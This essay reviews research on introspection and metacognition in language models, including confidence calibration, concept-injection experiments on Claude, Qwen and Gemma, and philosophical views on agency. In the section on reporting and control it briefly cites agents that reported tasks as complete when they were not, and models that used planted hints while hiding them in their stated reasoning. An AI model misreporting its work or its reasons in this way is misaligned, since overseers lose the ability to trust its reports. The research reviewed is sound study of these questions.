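One measure of monitoring is the chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. In 60 × 20 = 1,200 pairs, only the right answer is marked "sure". In 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, only the wrong one is. The ratings tie in the other 800, which count half:

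(1,200 + 800/2) / 2,100 ≈ 0.76

Random ratings would score about 0.5, and perfect ones would score 1. Calibration is separate from this score and measures whether confidence matches accuracy. For example, the answers that a calibrated system gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. A system that got 70 percent of its answers right and gave every answer 70 percent confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but it would score only 0.5 because its ratings wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

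A score of 0.76 doesn't show that the system has access to its own states. Suppose 70 of the questions were about famous people and 30 about obscure ones, and the system was "sure" whenever the person was famous. If it got 60 of the famous people and 10 of the obscure ones right, the table would be the same. Someone who knew nothing about the system could apply this rule just by reading the questions.

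Psychologists sometimes use a ratio, meta-d′/d′, to compare how well a person's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones with how well she does the task. Van Duijn and colleagues report that researchers now apply such measures to language models. The ratio corrects for skill at the task, but it doesn't show where the confidence comes from.

Early work on self-knowledge in language models was mostly about confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that models gave well-calibrated scores to multiple-choice answers and could learn to predict, before seeing the options, whether they knew an answer. Later results were more mixed. According to van Duijn and colleagues, training with human feedback made GPT-4's probabilities less well calibrated, and models are mostly overconfident when they state their confidence in words.

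### Privileged access

People usually know when they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. Philosophers call this privileged access, a way of knowing one's own mental states that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain why privileged access matters for language models. A model's report about itself might depend on internal states that outsiders can't observe, or it might be an inference that anyone could make from public evidence.

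Comşa and Shanahan propose a definition of introspection that does not require privileged access in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). By their definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. In one example, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from the sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues object that someone who learned from a thermometer that she had a fever would also be introspecting by this definition. They require introspection to use a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

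Song and colleagues repeated the temperature task with four models from OpenAI and Google. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

The models evidently weren't introspecting, but temperature is an odd test of introspection. The surrounding program applies it, so it is not a state of the network, and the model has no direct access to it.

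An earlier paper by Binder and colleagues, *Looking Inward* (2024), found better evidence of privileged access. They trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. However, *Self-Interpretability*, by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), points out that a model could do this by working out its response and then reporting the feature it was asked about. Similarly, a person can predict whether she would laugh at a joke by imagining someone telling it, without knowing what makes it funny.

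Plunkett and colleagues therefore tested whether models can describe what drives their decisions. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary characters. One of these, called Macbeth, was shopping for a flat. Each character compared two options on five attributes and chose the one with the higher score:

score = ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂ + ω₃a₃ + ω₄a₄ + ω₅a₅

The a's describe the option, such as its size or ceiling height, and the ω's are weights that Plunkett and colleagues drew at random between −100 and +100. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height was 80 and his weight for size was −20, he would tend to choose small flats with high ceilings. The researchers showed the models 50 choices by each character but never the weights. They then had the models make new choices, and used these to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, where the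 models couldn't look back at their choices, the researchers asked them to report the weights.

| Correlation between reported and learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80. The training on accurate reports also raised the correlation for characters the models had never seen, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

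The preference weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense. But Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected, because training them to make certain choices might also have taught them to give matching descriptions. Similarly, someone may know as a fact about herself that she likes high ceilings, without introspecting each time she views a flat.

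### Inserting a concept

It is easier to check a report about an internal state if the experimenter put the state there. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study first released in October 2025, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report:

- **Accuracy:** the report describes the internal state correctly.
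- **Grounding:** the report would have been different if the state had been different.
- **Internality:** the state influences the report from inside the model, so the model doesn't learn about it by reading its own output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and doesn't just put the state into words.

Lindsey found the pattern of activations for "bread" by recording the model's activations when a prompt asked about bread and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts", asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations during the conversation. The yes-or-no question is important because a pattern for bread would naturally make a model more likely to say "bread", but there is no obvious reason for it to make the model say that it had noticed something.

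At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released models never claimed to detect a thought. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

Failures were much more common than successes. After an injection of "ocean", a model denied that there was an injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey also warns that models may invent details in their successful reports, such as how the thought felt.

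Other researchers have since found the effect in models whose weights are public. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) tested 500. The table gives the highest rates at any layer for Qwen and Llama, excluding incoherent replies.

| Study | Model | Detected | Detected and named | False alarms |
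|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | – | About 20% | None |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B, refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B before post-training | About 40% | – | 42.3% |

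Post-training turns a model that only predicts text into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought about equally often whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, Macar and colleagues found that the ability to detect injected thoughts first appeared when developers trained the model to favour the better of two answers, even though none of this training was about injected thoughts. Post-training also seems to hide part of the ability, because detection rose sharply when the researchers suppressed the activations that lead the model to refuse requests.

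### What the models detect

Qwen detected far more injected concepts than it could name. When it named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 percent of the time, whereas a vague sense of the injected concept should have produced related guesses. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is.

Further evidence came from putting the injected word in the model's previous reply, so that the reply was "Bread" instead of the usual "Ok". At one layer this raised correct naming of the word from 6.1 to 23.8 percent, but detection never rose by more than 11.4 percentage points. The model probably detects the injection and identifies its content in different ways.

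Some of the detections may only reflect a tendency to say "yes". At one setting, Qwen with an injected concept also said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the detection rate there, so the tendency doesn't explain all the detections. But at many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself.

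Macar and colleagues traced the mechanism inside Gemma. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to many different disturbances and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "No". For 23 percent of pairs of easily detected concepts, moving the activations from either concept towards the other triggered detection. A simple push towards "yes" can't fully explain this, because opposite movements would then have opposite effects.

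Even a complicated detector of changes to a model's activations may not be introspective. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would detect many injections, but it would be no more introspective than a thermostat. For introspection, they require both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation of another representation.

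Singh and colleagues also added a condition to Lindsey's experiment. In some trials they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing unusual, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the models could also choose the prompt as the cause, they still failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart.

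This is good evidence that these models detect something unusual rather than injections specifically, but weaker evidence that they don't monitor themselves. A woman may know that she feels dizzy without knowing whether a drug or standing up too fast caused it. Singh and colleagues accept this point and claim only that the experiments don't establish introspection.

The criticism by Singh and colleagues is more damaging to the belief study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models labelled their own belief dominance with 42 to 54 percent accuracy on factual questions. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50 to 57 percent of the time. The classifier had no access to the models' later processing, so the labels were as predictable from the question as "sure" was from a person's fame.

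In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers disturb a model's activations at one position or at none, without changing the text, and ask the model which position, if any, they disturbed. They identify one component that affects whether the model reports a disturbance and another that affects which position it names. This suggests that a model's reports can depend on where a disturbance is as well as on whether there is one.

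All these experiments disturb the model artificially, so they may not show much about its access to ordinary states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds some overlap, since components that detect artificial changes also help to report signals that arise naturally in the model. But the paper takes no position on whether models have privileged access without special training.

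An experiment that finds no introspection may be too small to detect a weak effect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) therefore calculates how large an effect could go undetected.

### Reporting and controlling

Self-monitoring gives a system control only if the system uses it to decide what to do. Suppose the system that got 70 of 100 questions right can look up 30 answers, and always gets the right answer when it does. If it looks up the 30 it marked "unsure", it corrects 20 mistakes and ends up with 90 right. If it picks 30 at random, it corrects about 9 and ends up with about 79. Using its ratings to choose therefore gets it about 11 more right answers. If it only prints the ratings next to its answers, they may help a reader, but they don't change how many it gets right.

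An experimenter could test for control by strengthening the activations that represent doubt while keeping the question the same. If the system then looks up more answers, rather than only reporting more often that it is unsure, its monitoring guides its behaviour.

van Duijn and colleagues judge the evidence for control to be even thinner than the evidence for monitoring, because models often don't use their monitoring signals to regulate what they do. They also describe language-model agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

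Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal representations. In one experiment, Lindsey told models to write an unrelated sentence while either thinking or not thinking about aquariums. The models represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them. Both instructions mentioned aquariums, so the mention alone doesn't explain the difference. But this control comes from following an instruction, and the result doesn't require the models to have monitored their own states.

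In an experiment more relevant to agency, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model responded that the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. It apparently checked its earlier activations for something like an intention. People can often tell in a similar way that they didn't mean to raise an arm when a magnetic pulse made it rise.

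This partly meets Keshet's demand that an agent take its actions as its own, but it also shows how easily an experimenter can create the impression of an intention. The model disowned the word only when asked about it. If it had corrected the word unprompted, its monitoring would have controlled its behaviour as well as its report.

Voyager does correct itself, because the result of its self-check determines whether it tries again. But this check covers only what happened in the game, not how GPT-4 arrived at its code, and a thermostat also checks the results of its actions. An engineer could easily make Voyager monitor its own thinking by having it record how often its self-checks were wrong and give extra scrutiny to the kinds of task where they often were. van Duijn and colleagues similarly suggest that metacognition may arise in a system as a whole rather than within a single model.

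People sometimes misreport why they do things. In work that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers tended to choose the right-hand pair from a row of identical stockings, then explained that it was better made. Language models also make up explanations. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which models used hints that researchers had planted in a question, but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. The shoppers still chose the stockings even though they were wrong about their reasons, so a model's false explanation doesn't show that it failed to act, though it is a good reason not to rely on what the model says about itself.

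### Whether an agent must reflect

Danielle Swanepoel treats self-knowledge as a condition of agency. As Swanepoel and Corks summarise her earlier work, an agent needs at least four things: deliberative self-reflection, awareness of itself in time, critical awareness of its environment, and norm violation. She concludes that AI lacks at least two of these, including norm violation.

Even if she is right about AI, these conditions are too demanding for agency in general. *The Problem of Action* (Frankfurt, 1978) gives a good counterexample. A spider that walks across the floor is doing something, but if a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls them, the same movements merely happen to it. The spider presumably doesn't deliberate about itself in either case. Li and colleagues report that pigeons seek out information that makes a difficult task easier, which may be a sign that they monitor what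 they know. Psychologists dispute such interpretations, but pecking is something pigeons do whether or not they monitor what they know.

Metacognition isn't sufficient for agency either. A thermostat could switch to a spare sensor whenever readings from its main one become erratic. It would then be monitoring the reliability of its own measurements and changing its behaviour accordingly. Many language models don't use their confidence this way. But we would have no more reason to consider this thermostat an agent than one with a single sensor.

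Reflection is more plausibly a condition of personhood, free will or autonomy than of agency itself. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants his desire to stay clean to determine what he does. Frankfurt called a second-order desire of this kind a second-order volition. Another addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, takes the drug without caring which of his desires wins. For Frankfurt, the wanton is not a person in the full sense and can't have free will, but he still acts when he takes the drug. Formosa and colleagues similarly require reflection on one's values only for autonomous agency.

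A language model's statement that it wished it were less inclined to flatter people would be poor evidence of a volition, because its training text includes many people's regrets about their own habits. If a language-model agent noticed flattery in its old replies, added a warning to its stored notes without being asked, and then flattered its users less, it would have used its monitoring to change which of its tendencies controlled its behaviour, as the unwilling addict would like to do. To test whether the agent cared about the result, an experimenter could delete the note and see whether it noticed the flattery returning and tried something else.

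Fenoglio ties commitments to human practice, so he would deny that even this gave the agent any commitments. If he is right, nobody could hold the agent to its resolution as they could a person. But an agent may not need commitments to determine its own behaviour, since the spider has none and still controls its walking.
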